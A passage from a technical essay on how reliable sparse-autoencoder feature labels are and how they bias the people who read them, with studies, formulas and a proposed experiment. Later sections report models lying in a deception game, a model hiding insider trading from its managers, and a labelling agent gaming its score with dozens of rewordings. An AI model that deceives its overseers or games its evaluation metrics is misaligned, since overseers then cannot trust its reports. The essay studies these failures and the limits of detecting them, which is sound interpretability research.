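| Wording of the label | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 |

The first row is the most troubling, because drawing different passages from the same corpus does not change how interpretable a feature is. Yet the ten features with the highest simulation or detection scores in one draw overlapped with the top ten in another about as much as two random sets would. Anyone who picks the highest-scoring features from a dictionary could get an almost entirely different list by running the test again on new passages.

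Low values in the second row are easier to explain, because a feature for computer code might well have a clear pattern on GitHub and none on Wikipedia. But scores were also inconsistent between two corpora of general web text, where this explanation doesn't apply.

Averages were much steadier than individual scores. Across four corpora, the average detection score for Pythia stayed between 0.66 and 0.69. The comparison by Heap and colleagues can therefore hold despite the poor reliability of fuzzing, because it relies on averages over many features. Comparisons between SAE designs are less secure because the differences are small. In Pythia's simulation scores, which passages were drawn accounted for 59% of the variance, and the SAE design for less than 7%.

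van der Ben and colleagues describe these shares as approximate, and they studied one layer in each model. They also used the same judge model throughout. Since Paulo and colleagues found that larger judges give higher scores to the same labels, scores from different papers probably vary even more. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, make a related objection to the whole approach. They call it an indirect way to measure a feature's interpretability, because the score also depends on how somebody chose to write the label.

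### Expert labels that scored worse

If the scores reward the wrong things, careful labels might score lower than careless ones. Parkhamchuk and Payne reported a possible case in a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong. They first audited labels that EleutherAI's Delphi library had produced for the first 50 features of a Gemma 2 2B dictionary, with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the explainer.

They wanted a label to cover most of the feature's firings, stay short, hold up on edge cases, have clear limits and mention any clear effect on the output. By their judgement, 19 of the 50 labels (38%) failed on at least one of these:

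| Main problem | Labels | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Too broad or too narrow | 7 | A list of tokens that missed a pattern involving paragraph breaks |
| Describes the input, when the feature is mainly about the next token | 7 | Missed that the feature anticipates words related to applications |
| Unclear or too long | 3 | 89 words on weekdays and times, for a feature about event announcements |
| Factually wrong | 2 | "Short substrings", for tokens ending in "u" |

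With only 50 features, the 38% figure has a 95% confidence interval of about 26% to 52%, and all of the features came from one layer of one model. Parkhamchuk and Payne judged the labels themselves, against criteria they had chosen. Those criteria cover more than whether a label accurately describes when a feature fires, and only nine labels (18%) failed for being too broad, too narrow or factually wrong.

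They then built an AI agent to write better labels. It could test its ideas on new sentences, look at weak activations and steer the model. They also asked interpretability researchers to write labels with Neuronpedia's tools, including test prompts and steering. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored all three sets of labels on 27 features:

| Measure | Experts' labels | Agent's labels | Delphi's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
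| Detection | 58.0% | 80.9% | 85.1% |
| Fuzzing | 58.9% | 76.5% | 78.8% |
| Embedding | 85.9% | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| Average of the three tests | 67.6% | 81.6% | 83.8% |
| Number of features with the best score | 1 | 13 | 13 |

The embedding score measures how close a label is in meaning to the passages. The summary at the top of the post gives 58% for the experts, 82% for the agent and 84% for Delphi, but the experts' figure is for detection alone, while the other two are averages over all three tests. The experts' average over all three is 67.6%, compared with 81.6% for the agent and 83.8% for Delphi, which is still a large gap.

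Parkhamchuk and Payne think the expert labels were better and that the scoring penalised them for their caveats. The strongest firings are less than 2% of a feature's total, and the weaker ones look much noisier. A label that accounts for the weaker firings is more complicated, and the judge model has trouble applying it.

For one feature, the judge probably misapplied the expert label. Delphi's label, "The phrase 'so far'", scored 97.5% on detection, while the expert label, which covered "so far", "thus far" and "to date", scored 59%. Every passage that fits Delphi's label also fits the expert's, so with the expert label, a judge that applied both correctly would have recognised at least as many of the passages where the feature fires. The expert label could lose points only on passages that contain "thus far" or "to date" but don't make the feature fire, and those phrases are far too rare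 in random text to explain a drop of almost 40 points.

Another feature supports the opposite conclusion. Its expert label, about grammatical words used in nonstandard ways, scored 30.5% on detection and 26.5% on fuzzing. A label that only confused the judge should score around 50%. Scores this far below chance mean that the judge tended to pick the wrong passages, so the label misled at least this judge. Parkhamchuk and Payne say that the label was accurate when they tested it by hand, but they don't show that anyone else could use it to predict when the feature fires.

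A third expert label described the feature as anticipating a next word related to applications. It scored 55%, against 85.5% for Delphi's description of the input. Detection measures only how well a label predicts when the feature fires. The low score may therefore be correct even if the label is right about the feature's role, which is what the expert was trying to describe.

So for many of the 27 features, the expert labels may really have predicted firing less well. The experts may also have been at a disadvantage, because they worked from Neuronpedia's examples, while the test passages came from the same corpus as Delphi's examples. The claim that their labels were better is partly circular, since the experts wrote them to meet the audit's own criteria. Asking people who hadn't seen the features to predict firings from each set of labels would help settle the matter.

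The agent's behaviour is clearer evidence of what happens when a score becomes a target. On one feature, it tested four theories, then tried 45 rewordings without further investigation, trying to gain two points. It seldom used steering, which could have revealed effects on the output, because steering didn't raise its detection or fuzzing scores. A simple script did better than both the agent and Delphi by trying several labelling strategies and keeping the highest-scoring label.

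Scores were also higher for features whose activation was concentrated on a single token. For the five features with at least half of their total activation on one token, the best of the three labels averaged 91.6%. For the five whose activation was most spread out, it averaged 76.7%. These groups are tiny, but the pattern fits the high scores that Heap and colleagues found for single-token features in random networks. Selecting features by score may favour the simplest ones, which are rarely the ones an investigator most wants to understand.

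### One label for 101 features

A label can also be accurate without identifying the feature. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, uses the term descriptive collision for cases in which several features have the same label. He analysed 722 features from Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-70M that researchers had labelled by hand for an earlier project. (His separate counts for the two models add up to 747, and the one duplicate he mentions doesn't explain the difference.)

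The 722 features had only 235 distinct labels. About 82% of the features shared a label with at least one other, and 101 were labeled "plural nouns". Some of the researchers' notes on those 101 features record differences missing from the label, such as firing in algebra, in scientific writing or in several languages.

McCann measures how much a label narrows down which feature it belongs to. If there are $N$ features and $n_a$ of them have label $a$, the information that a label provides on average, in bits, is:

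$$I = \log_2 N - \sum_a \frac{n_a}{N} \log_2 n_a$$

Each bit of information halves the number of candidate features. Picking one feature out of 722 takes 9.50 bits, and the labels provide 6.65. The remaining 2.85 bits amount to a choice among about seven features, but the label "plural nouns" leaves the reader with 101 candidates.

McCann also proves that detection scores can't reveal a collision. A detection score depends only on a feature's label and on which test passages make the feature fire. Two features with the same label that fire on exactly the same test passages must therefore get the same score, however high it is.

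The proof is correct but covers an extreme case, in which two features fire on all the same text and no description of when they fire could distinguish them. Features that share a label but fire on different text are a more practical concern, and detection can sometimes expose those. For example, a feature labelled "plural nouns" that fires on them only in algebra would get a lower score, because many of the random passages where it doesn't fire would contain a plural noun. A rarer concept wouldn't lower the score in this way. Two features labelled "diseases", one for medical journals and one for news reports, could both score very highly, because few random passages mention a disease.

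McCann's main proposal, discrimination scoring, compares a feature with its neighbours directly. For a feature $f$ with label $E(f)$, it takes the $k$ features that fire on the most similar text. For each neighbour $g$, it draws pairs of passages: $t^+$ makes $f$ fire but not $g$, and $t^-$ makes $g$ fire but not $f$. The judge $J$ estimates from the label how likely $f$ is to fire on each passage:

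$$S_{\text{disc}} = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{g} \Pr\left[J(t^+, E(f)) > J(t^-, E(f))\right]$$

If the label fits both features equally well, the judge can only guess, and the score is about 0.5. A label that mentioned medical journals would score much higher than "diseases" on the same pairs. With eight neighbours and four pairs for each, McCann estimates that the test would cost about 32 times as much as an ordinary detection score. He hasn't run it on any labels.

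He also suggests a simple correction, dividing a label's detection score by the number of features that share the label. A score of 0.95 for "plural nouns" would become 0.009. This seems too harsh, since the label may describe each feature well, and it may be useful for a model to represent plural nouns in several layers.

People wrote all 722 labels. McCann argues that collisions should be at least as common among machine-written labels, because explainer models are given fewer examples and their labels only have to predict firing. He didn't measure this, and collisions could be less common if explainers write longer and more varied labels. But counting identical labels misses many cases where labels fail to describe how features differ. Ronge and colleagues found five coffee features in one layer of Llama 3.1 8B, all with different labels. McCann's method would count no collisions among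 them, although most of the labels didn't match how the features differed.

### What a good score rules out

Label scores do separate real patterns from noise. When Paulo and colleagues labelled features from an untrained SAE, the labels scored 0.54 for detection and 0.55 for fuzzing, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. Labels for a trained SAE on Gemma 2 9B scored 0.74 and 0.76. A score well above chance, especially one that holds up over several draws of passages, is good evidence that the label contains real information about when the feature fires. Averages over hundreds of features can also show that one labelling method is much worse than another.

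Detection scores are useful for discarding bad labels, but an investigator usually has to choose between two plausible ones. Suppose the label "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" had a detection score of 0.95. The feature would then be very unlikely to fire on arbitrary text. But the label "words of moral disapproval" might also score 0.95, because random passages rarely contain either guilt or moral disapproval. The investigator would then have no reason, based on the score, to prefer the label about the model's apparent guilt to the one about vocabulary.

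## What a label does to the person who reads it

An investigator who doubts a label can check it against the activations, but a dashboard shows only one label and shows it first, so the investigator may see the activations as that label describes them. "Anchoring" is a convenient name for this effect, but psychologists use the word more narrowly, and other well-known effects could also lead people to misread the activations in this way.

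### Anchoring on a number

*Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) describes a demonstration in which people watched a spin of a wheel of fortune marked from 0 to 100. They said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number the wheel landed on, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25 in the group that got 10 and 45 in the group that got 65. The starting numbers were 55 points apart and the estimates 20 points apart, so about 36% of an arbitrary difference carried over into people's answers. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

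Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that people start from the number and adjust too little. People can also produce the starting point themselves. High school students had five seconds to estimate the product of the numbers from 1 to 8, which is 40,320. Their median answer was 512 when the sequence began with 1 × 2 × 3 and 2,250 when it began with 8 × 7 × 6, presumably because they extrapolated from the first few steps.

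Adjustment from a given number is a poor model of how a feature label affects its reader, because the label contains no number. It might describe a reader who sees a score of 95 out of 100 beside a label and then guesses how reliable the label is. The multiplication result is more relevant, because a reader without a label also has a starting point, probably the first few passages.

### Seeing what the name suggests

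In 1932, Carmichael, Hogan and Walter showed people simple ambiguous figures, gave the figures names, and later had people draw them from memory. Two circles joined by a line might be called "eyeglasses" for one group and "dumbbells" for another. The drawings tended to look more like the named object, and *Bartlett's Schema Theory* (2012) reproduces pairs in which the same figure was drawn as two different objects. According to a summary by Online Learning College, 86 of the 95 participants were in the experimental group. That leaves only nine in the control group, so the experiment is better evidence that different names produce different drawings than that drawings of named figures differ from drawings of unnamed ones.

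This is much closer to a feature label, which is also a few words attached to ambiguous material. But people drew the figures from memory, whereas someone reading a dashboard has the passages on the screen. The name may have changed what people remembered and not what they saw. For feature labels, an effect on memory would matter most when somebody writes up an investigation a day later.

Tversky and Kahneman also describe an experiment by Chapman and Chapman that resembles reading a list of activations. People saw the diagnoses of hypothetical mental patients, along with a drawing of a person by each patient. Afterwards they estimated how often each diagnosis had appeared with details of the drawings, such as peculiar eyes. They greatly overestimated how often suspicious patients had drawn peculiar eyes, because people associate suspicion with the eyes. The error persisted even when the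 actual correlation was negative, and it kept people from detecting real relationships.

"Guilt" and "dishonest" seem to belong together in the same way. Someone who read twenty passages under the label "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" might later believe that most involved guilt, even if few did. These two effects are the most plausible in this section for feature labels, because in both, the meaning of a word changes how people interpret or remember other material.

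### Tests that cannot fail

Readers can also test a label badly. In *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, Wason (1960) told 29 psychology students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a rule. The students tried to discover the rule by proposing other sets of three numbers, and he told them whether each set followed it. He asked them to announce a rule only when they felt highly confident.

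The rule was that the numbers increase, and only six students got it right at their first announcement. A typical wrong answer was that the numbers go up in twos. Students tested this idea with sets such as 8, 10, 12, which could not expose the mistake because every set that goes up in twos also increases. The six successful students had tried eight sets on average, while those who first announced a wrong rule had tried 3.7.

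Students tended to keep their first ideas. Of the 22 whose first rule was wrong, 18 had given at least part of that rule as the reason for their first test. Three students announced the same rule more than once in different words, apparently believing that they had changed it. Still, ten of the 13 students who made exactly one wrong announcement got the rule right on their next try.

In *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, Klayman and Ha (1987) show that the usual advice to test cases that don't fit one's hypothesis is often bad. They describe a "positive test strategy", in which people test cases where they expect to find a property, or examine cases where they already know it is present. When the property is rare, this strategy is usually the quickest way to find a mistake. It fails in Wason's task because every case that fits the students' rule also fits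 the real one.

Their argument carries over to feature labels. Let $p$ be the share of passages on which a feature fires, and suppose that the label fits the same share. The numbers of silent cases and off-label firings must then be equal. Silent cases occur only among the few passages that fit the label, while off-label firings are scattered among the many that don't. If $z^+$ is the chance that a fitting passage is a silent case, and $z^-$ is the chance that the feature fires on a passage that doesn't fit, then:

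$$\frac{z^+}{z^-} = \frac{1-p}{p}$$

The invented feature, which fires on corrected numbers, is active on 1,000 of 312,500 passages. That makes the ratio about 310, so each test on fitting text would be about 310 times as likely to reveal an error. Its label, "medication dosages", actually fits 2,000 passages, so the formula is only approximate here, but the exact figures follow from the same counts:

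| What the reader checks | Error it can reveal | Chance of finding one per check |
|---|---|---|
| A random passage that fits the label | Silent case | 95% |
| A random passage that doesn't fit the label | Off-label firing | 0.3% |
| A random passage on which the feature fires | Off-label firing | 90% |
| A random passage on which the feature is silent | Silent case | 0.6% |
| A top-activating example | Off-label firing | 0% |

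Typing one ordinary dosage into Neuronpedia's test box would probably show that this label is wrong, while reading every top-activating example would not. A preference for cases that fit the label is therefore a smaller problem than it first appears. Readers are more likely to go wrong because they run no tests of their own and rely on examples chosen for strong activation.

The exception is a label whose only error is being too narrow, as in Wason's task. If the feature fired on every dosage and on many other numbers, checking dosages would not reveal the mistake. A reader would have to look at a random sample of the feature's firings.

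A good test also helps only if the reader accepts its result. Klayman and Ha note that researchers have used "confirmation bias" to mean several things, including a tendency to discredit or reinterpret evidence against a belief. Someone who typed in a sentence with a dosage and saw no activation could decide that the sentence was badly worded instead of doubting the label.

### How a wrong label could reach a write-up

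Together, these effects suggest how a reader could look straight at evidence against a label and still repeat it. Suppose a dashboard shows the invented feature's passages under the label "medication dosages":

1. The reader sees the label before any of the passages.
2. The reader notices that the strongest passages, about 50 mg, 20 mg per hour and 75 mg of aspirin, all fit.
3. A passage that reads "set it to 40 and check again in the morning" is about a thermostat, but the excerpt doesn't make this clear, and the reader takes it to be about a drip.
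4. The reader sees the train time, which has an activation of 2.4, and dismisses it as noise.
5. The reader writes that "the medication dosage feature was active", and leaves out both the train and the thermostat.

The first step is how most dashboards work. Some readers have a concept in mind even earlier. In the tool built by Li and colleagues, the user types in a concept and the tool finds matching features, so people choose a feature because its label matches what they were looking for. One of the tool's design goals is to recommend other features when the expected one fails to respond. This helps users find a better feature, but it also makes it easy to move on from a failed test without asking what was wrong with the label.

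The second step doesn't require any bias, since the strongest passages really fit the label. The reader may still become too confident. Tversky and Kahneman report that people are more confident when they predict a student's final grades from a record of straight Bs than from a mixture of As and Cs. They note that repetitive evidence raises confidence even as it lowers accuracy. Top-activating examples are often near-duplicates, so a reader may learn very little more from twenty of them than from the first three.

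The experiment with eyeglasses and dumbbells supports the third step, but only by analogy. The fourth is harder to judge, because the reader will sometimes be right to ignore weak activations. Ignoring them makes sense for the Arabic-script feature, whose weakest activations were mostly on other text, but it would hide 90% of what the invented feature does.

The fifth step depends on how people write. A short phrase omits the activations, but nobody seems to have counted how often people notice an exception and then leave it out.

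### Evidence from other kinds of explanation

No published experiment appears to have compared the conclusions people draw from the same activations with and without a label. The claim that labels bias readers is therefore a hypothesis, though an intuitive one. The closest evidence comes from studies of people who read other kinds of explanations of what a model was doing.

People can misread even a direct display. Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022), in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, showed 50 crowdworkers 150 sentences from reviews. Each word was shaded, supposedly by its importance to a model but actually at random. The workers rated the importance of one word in each sentence to the model on a scale from 1 to 7. They could read the answer from the shading, but their 7,500 ratings also depended on irrelevant features such as capitalisation and word length,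 with shorter words tending to get lower ratings. Replacing the shading with bar charts removed the effect of word length.

Neuronpedia also shades tokens, so its readers may pay too much attention to long words with or without a label. But the experiment has no equivalent of a label, so we can't use it to estimate how much a label would add.

Prior beliefs can have a much larger effect. Belief bias is the tendency to judge a claim by whether it is believable, regardless of the logic behind it. In *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations*, González, Rogers and Søgaard (2021) had 123 crowdworkers read questions and passages and predict a model's answers. The study used two models. One usually answered correctly, and the team had trained the other to pick the first place the question's last word appeared in the passage, which was seldom the right answer. Some participants also saw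 highlights on the ten words that had most influenced the model, calculated by one of two methods. Everyone saw the model's real answer after each prediction.

| What people saw | Predicted the good model's answer | Predicted the poor model's answer | Gave the true answer for the poor model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No highlights | 45% | 16% | 48% |
| Highlights from gradients | 79% | 69% | 6% |
| Highlights from integrated gradients | 84% | 58% | 22% |

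Without highlights, people kept predicting that the model would give the true answer, though it rarely did. Even after repeated feedback, they never worked out its very simple rule. With highlights, most of their predictions were right. This is good evidence both that beliefs can survive contrary evidence and that a suitable explanation can overcome them. But a label gives people an interpretation of what they are looking at, whereas highlights only direct their attention.

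Of the two highlighting methods, integrated gradients did better with the good model, where people could rely on what they already believed, and plain gradients did better with the poor one. A study of labels could go wrong in the same way if it used only features that behave as readers expect.

In *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors*, Pafla, Larson and Hancock (2024) warn of "explanation confirmation bias". People may judge an explanation by whether it highlights what they already thought was relevant, and a convincing explanation of a wrong answer can then do harm. In their experiment, 136 people answered questions about passages with help from an AI that was right half the time. Participants who trusted the AI more, and those who were more satisfied with its explanations, tended to do worse.

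That correlation is weak evidence that explanations mislead people. When an AI is wrong half the time, people who distrust it will do better whatever explanations they see. Two control groups that saw no explanations did better than the groups that saw several common types, but the differences in performance between conditions were not significant.

*Can AI Help Explain AI?* (Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel, 2026) comes closest to comparing a display with and without a machine-written description. In seven scenarios, the study showed 128 people charts that explain a model's decisions, for example by showing how much each input contributed. Each person saw some charts alone and some with an explanation written by GPT-5.6 Sol. The text raised people's ratings of their own understanding by 0.35 points and of their trust in the AI by 0.26, on five-point scales. The gains were largest among people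 with the least experience of such charts.

People rated how well they felt they understood, but nobody tested their understanding. Higher ratings could mean that the text taught them something or only that it sounded clear. The experiment therefore shows that machine-written text can make a technical display more convincing to novices, which is one part of the worry about labels. Truss and colleagues also cite earlier research in which correct AI advice came with wrong explanations. People inferred faulty ways of reasoning from the explanations and kept using them after they no longer had the AI's help.

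Reading a label is also a little like annotating data when a language model has already suggested the answer. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, studied a similar decision in a trivia tournament with 23 experienced players. For each question, a team agreed on its own answer, then saw suggestions from two AI teammates, with confidence scores and explanations, before giving a final answer. The researchers could compare the two answers to see what the suggestions changed.

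Over 1,440 decisions, the players handled the suggestions well. They gave up a correct answer for a wrong suggestion only 1.7% of the time, and failed to adopt a correct suggestion 3.9% of the time. But when one AI agreed with a team's wrong first answer, teams failed to adopt a correct suggestion 64.5% of the time, and strong teams were particularly prone to this.

Agreement is even less informative for someone reading a dashboard than it was for these teams. A researcher may look at the top-activating examples, guess "medication dosages", and then find that the label matches. The match adds hardly any evidence, because the explainer model was given the same examples and both could easily have made the same mistake.

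### When a label helps

Hints can also help people see what is there. Some photographs reduced to pure black and white look like meaningless blotches until somebody says what they show, and then the object is much easier to recognise. People find the odd one out among unfamiliar shapes more easily once they know the shapes are rotated numbers. A correct label could similarly help a novice see the pattern in forty fragments of text with scattered tokens marked.

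Readers still form preconceptions when the label is hidden. Annotators in the BERT study from Google sometimes saw patterns even in randomly chosen sentences. The students in Wason's experiment came up with their wrong rules themselves, and most built them on the first idea they tested. A reader without a label may get attached to whatever the first three passages suggest, though an explainer that has seen forty could easily produce a better label.

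Experienced readers may also discount labels. The trivia players seldom abandoned a correct answer because of a wrong suggestion, and the researchers who wrote labels for Parkhamchuk and Payne added so many caveats that their labels scored worse. People who work with features every day presumably know the labels are unreliable.

Experts can discount a label only if they have time to think about it. Klayman and Ha report that people test their ideas more widely when they have plenty of opportunities and no pressure to answer quickly, and González and colleagues cite evidence that time pressure makes people rely more on what they already believe. An expert who spends an hour on one feature will probably catch a bad label, but could behave much more like a novice when scanning several hundred labels in a transcript.

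### A direct test

An experiment could settle much of this fairly cheaply. Each reader would study a set of features, with about twenty passages for each, and write a description of when the feature fires. The features would rotate through four conditions, so that different readers saw the same feature in different ways:

| Condition | What the reader sees | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| No label | Passages and activations only | How well people do alone |
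| Correct label | A label that held up on a large random sample of passages | How much a good label helps |
| Wrong label | A label that fits the strongest passages and few of the others | How much a misleading label hurts |
| Label shown last | The same wrong label, after the reader has written a description | Whether people drop a better idea of their own |

The wrong label has to be plausible. If the experimenters put "Celtic languages" above a list of drug doses, readers would notice immediately, and we would learn little about how real labels affect them. A realistic choice would be a label that an explainer wrote from the top-activating examples alone.

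Each passage would also have to be long enough to include the earlier number. Otherwise, even a perfect reader would miss the invented feature's pattern in every condition.

The most important outcome is whether readers notice off-label firing. The experimenters can't simply ask them to mark passages that don't fit the label, because some readers won't have one. They could instead show everyone new passages and ask where the feature will fire. Half of these would be off-label firings, judged against the wrong label in every condition, and half would be passages on which the feature is silent. The score would be:

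$$S = \text{share of off-label firings predicted to fire} - \text{share of silent passages predicted to fire}$$

A reader who expected the feature to fire on six of ten off-label passages and two of ten silent ones would score 0.4. Someone who expected it to fire on every passage would score 0. If five of the ten silent passages contained ordinary dosages, a reader who applied the label "medication dosages" strictly would score −0.5.

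Readers should also rate their confidence and write a one-sentence summary for a colleague. The confidence ratings would show whether a label makes people more confident without making them more accurate. The trust ratings that Truss and colleagues collected cannot show this. The summaries would show whether people pass on the exceptions they noticed.

The experiment wouldn't have to be very large. Suppose that 50% of descriptions mention the off-label pattern when there is no label, and 35% do when the label is wrong. The experiment would need about 166 independent descriptions per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. Descriptions by the same person are not independent, so it would need more if each reader described several features. With five features per reader in each condition, and a correlation of 0.2 between answers from the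 same reader, the number would rise by a factor of 1.8, to about 300 per condition. Sixty readers could supply that many, and Truss and colleagues recruited more than twice that number of readers.

Readers would soon become suspicious if most of the labels were wrong, and suspicion would then help them, as it did in the experiment by Pafla and colleagues. Adding features with good labels would help keep the share of wrong labels realistic. The experimenters should also recruit both novices and interpretability researchers, since the effect could be large in one group and absent in the other.

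A fifth condition could show readers two rival labels. Klayman and Ha describe a version of Wason's task in which the experimenters classed every set of numbers as either "DAX" or "MED" and didn't call any of them wrong. People still tested sets they expected to fit, but they did so for two rules at once, and far more of them found the answer.

The results would also help decide whether a dashboard should show labels at all. If a correct label raises the average score by $g$ and a wrong one lowers it by $l$, then labels help on average as long as the share of wrong ones is below:

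$$q^* = \frac{g}{g + l}$$

For example, if correct labels produced a gain of 0.2 and wrong labels a loss of 0.3, showing labels would be worthwhile on average as long as fewer than 40% of them were wrong.

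## Reading labelled features to explain a model failure

The experiment above would test readers on one feature at a time. Someone investigating a model failure usually reads dozens of labels at once and already knows what went wrong, so they can much more easily find labels that seem to explain it.

### The missing refund

Suppose, in an example where everything including the numbers is invented, that an online shop uses a language model to answer its customers. A customer writes, "I sent the kettle back two weeks ago. Last time you lied to me about hidden fees, so where is my $40?" The assistant looks up the order, finds a record marked "return approved", and replies, "Don't worry, I've issued your refund." But it never issued the refund, so the money doesn't arrive.

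An investigator feeds the conversation back through the model, runs an SAE on its activations, and lists the 40 features with the highest activation on any token. The list includes these:

| Rank | Label | Token where it is most active |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | the start of a reply | Don't |
| 3 | refunds, returns and exchanges | refund |
| 6 | actions the speaker has completed | issued |
| 10 | (no label) | approved |
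| 13 | words in status fields | approved |
| 18 | comforting or reassuring someone | worry |
| 22 | deception | lied |
| 31 | hidden or secret information | hidden |

The investigator correctly reports that features for deception, secrecy and reassurance were active, but this doesn't show that the model knowingly lied and then soothed the customer, as the investigator concludes. One reason, shown in the right-hand column, is that the deception and secrecy features fired on the customer's complaint, not on the assistant's reply.

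The ranking made this mistake easy because it combined features active on the customer's message, the order record and the assistant's reply. A list of features active on the reply alone would have left out both of them. Even that list would be a poor guide to what caused the reply, because the most active features don't always affect the output most, as the "John feels" example shows.

The investigator then picked three labels out of 40 because they fitted a lie. Suppose that even in an honest conversation, each label has a 10% chance of sounding as if it belongs in a story about lying. This is not a demanding standard, since labels about secrecy, persuasion, guilt, trust or excuses would all meet it. On average, four of the 40 labels would fit, and the chance of finding at least three is:

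$$1 - \sum_{k=0}^{2} \binom{40}{k}\, 0.1^k \times 0.9^{40-k} \approx 0.78$$

With a 5% chance per label, the result falls to 32%. But the investigator might have accepted a story about confusion, flattery or laziness just as readily. With four possible stories, the chance that at least one has three fitting labels rises to about 79%. These figures assume that the labels and the stories are independent. In practice, related features tend to fire together, so some transcripts would have no fitting labels and others would have many.

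The same list also supports a different explanation. The features for completed actions, status fields and returns suggest that the assistant mistook an approved return for a paid refund, and the labels give no reason to prefer the explanation that it lied.

### Dull labels and missing ones

Two features in the table fired on "approved", the word that may have caused the failure. One has no label and the other has a dull one, "words in status fields", so the investigator left both out of the explanation. Automated filters can also exclude features like these. The filter in *AuditBench* removes a lot of clutter but could easily discard "words in status fields" too.

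Tatsat and Shater (2026), in *Beyond the Black Box*, studied a failure very like the missing refund, in which an AI agent should call an external tool and doesn't. They trained a probe, which is a simple classifier that reads a model's internal state, to predict from SAE features whether the next step of a task needed a tool. For GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, the labels of the top five features were:

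- mathematical expressions, numbers
- numbers and numerical data
- legal and formal language
- numerical values, sequences
- coordinates, measurements

None of these five labels mentions a tool or a decision, and someone scanning a transcript to find out why an agent skipped a tool call would probably pass over them. One of the top features for Gemma 3 27B had an even less informative label, "high-freq common words, punctuation". A second probe, which predicted how risky the next action would be, had more obviously relevant labels in Gemma, such as "usernames, passwords, authentication". In GPT-OSS, its top five features included one labelled "motivation / overcoming challenges".

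Tatsat and Shater wrote labels for only a few selected features, using top-activating examples, and the probe doesn't use the labels to make its predictions. They call the labels "brief interpretability anchors" and say they are not definitive names for anything in the model. The labels can also anchor readers in a sense that Tatsat and Shater may not have meant, by biasing how they interpret the features.

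The top labels can also describe very little of what the probe relies on. When Tatsat and Shater set the ten most important features to zero in GPT-OSS, the probe's estimated probability that a tool was needed changed by 0.43 on average, and its decision flipped on four of ten test steps. In Gemma, zeroing the top 50 features changed the estimate by only 0.03 and flipped no decisions, and zeroing 200 flipped one of ten. An auditor who read Gemma's top five labels would therefore learn almost nothing about why the probe raised an alarm. Ten steps per model is a tiny sample, and the test doesn't show what caused the model itself, rather than the probe, to call a tool or not.

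Using SAE features also made the probes less accurate on new data from the same source. Probes trained directly on the models' activations were right 81.8% of the time for GPT-OSS and 81.0% for Gemma, against 75.3% and 71.4% for probes trained on SAE features. Results on a different benchmark were mixed. Tatsat and Shater accept this loss because they want evidence that an auditor can inspect. Whether it is a good trade depends on how much an auditor can learn from the label "numbers and numerical data", which is very little without other evidence.

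The results suggest a more ordinary explanation for the missing refund. In replayed tasks, GPT-OSS failed to call a tool on 34% of the steps that needed one, so skipping a call is common and doesn't require a motive. The probe flagged about 75% of those failures. On the main test set, it flagged 74% of all steps that needed a tool, which suggests that the signal is about as common when the model skips the call as when it makes it. A similar signal in the refund conversation may only reflect that the conversation needed a tool, so it wouldn't be enough to show that the model knew it had to issue a refund and chose not to.

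Features whose labels seem unrelated to honesty can also affect lying. In *The Secret Agenda*, turning down features labelled as deceptive failed to stop Llama 3.3 70B from lying in a game. The researchers tried more than 100 features and found only three exceptions of any kind. One was labelled "Articles and linking words in formal declarations", and a reader looking for a feature that controls honesty would have had no reason to start there. With that feature at its maximum setting, the model made guilty admissions that read like public apologies.

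### Searching by keyword

Suppose the investigator's colleague points out that the deception feature fired on the customer's words. The investigator searches the dictionary for labels containing "lie", "deceive", "conceal" or "manipulate", finds 100 features, and checks whether any of them fired on the reply. If each has a 3% chance of firing on an honest reply, about three will fire on average, and the chance of at least one is 95%:

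$$1 - 0.97^{100} \approx 0.95$$

So finding one means very little. The investigator would need to know how many fire on ordinary, truthful refund messages.

The opposite mistake is to conclude that the model was honest because none of them fired. In the other half of *The Secret Agenda*, the researchers gave models a made-up transcript of a game in which the model secretly led one faction and the other players demanded to know its side. All 38 models they tested lied at least once. The researchers then searched the labels in a dictionary of Gemma 2 features for words such as "deception", "dishonesty" and "falsehood", and checked whether the matching features fired during the lies.

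Features labelled "deception and betrayal", "falsehoods in political speech", "deception and manipulation" and "misinformation in news contexts" did not activate in most examples where the model lied. Only one feature, about secrecy in interactions, activated reliably. The same features also failed to activate on lies in selected examples from an earlier study, in which a model playing a stockbroker hid its insider trading from its managers.

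The labels suggest a possible reason. A feature can fire on text about deception, such as a news report on a fraud, without firing on deceptive text. The lie "I am a Liberal" contains no words about lying, and neither does the false claim "I've issued your refund", which would be worded the same way if it were true.

The study is small, with no computing budget and between 2 and 30 trials per model, and the researchers told the models to play ruthlessly to win. An appendix also lists two of the inactive features among those "consistently flagged", which may refer to the keyword search. Still, even a few clear lies told while the deception features were inactive show that their inactivity doesn't prove a model is being honest.

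### What a firing is worth

Suppose the investigator finds a much better feature, which fires on 90% of deceptive transcripts and only 5% of honest ones. Of the shop's 10,000 transcripts, 1% are deceptive. The feature fires on 90 of the 100 deceptive ones and on 495 of the 9,900 honest ones, so when it fires, the transcript is deceptive only about 15% of the time:

$$P(\text{deceptive} \mid \text{fires}) = \frac{0.9 \times 0.01}{0.9 \times 0.01 + 0.05 \times 0.99} \approx 0.15$$

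In the terms used earlier for scoring labels, "deception" would have a precision of 90% and a recall of 15%.

The investigator could fairly object that the refund transcript wasn't picked at random. The assistant said something false in it, and deception must be more common in transcripts with false statements than in transcripts overall. Suppose 20% of the assistant's false refund claims are lies and the rest are mistakes. If the feature still fires on 5% of the mistakes, then 82% of the false claims it fires on are lies.

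But the 5% came from ordinary transcripts, and people who have been waiting for their money write differently from other customers. They are more likely to use words like "lied". If the feature fires on 45% of the mistakes for this reason, the answer falls to 33%:

| Transcripts | Share that are deceptive | Feature fires on deceptive ones | Feature fires on the others | Chance that a firing means deception |
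|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1% | 90% | 5% | 15% |
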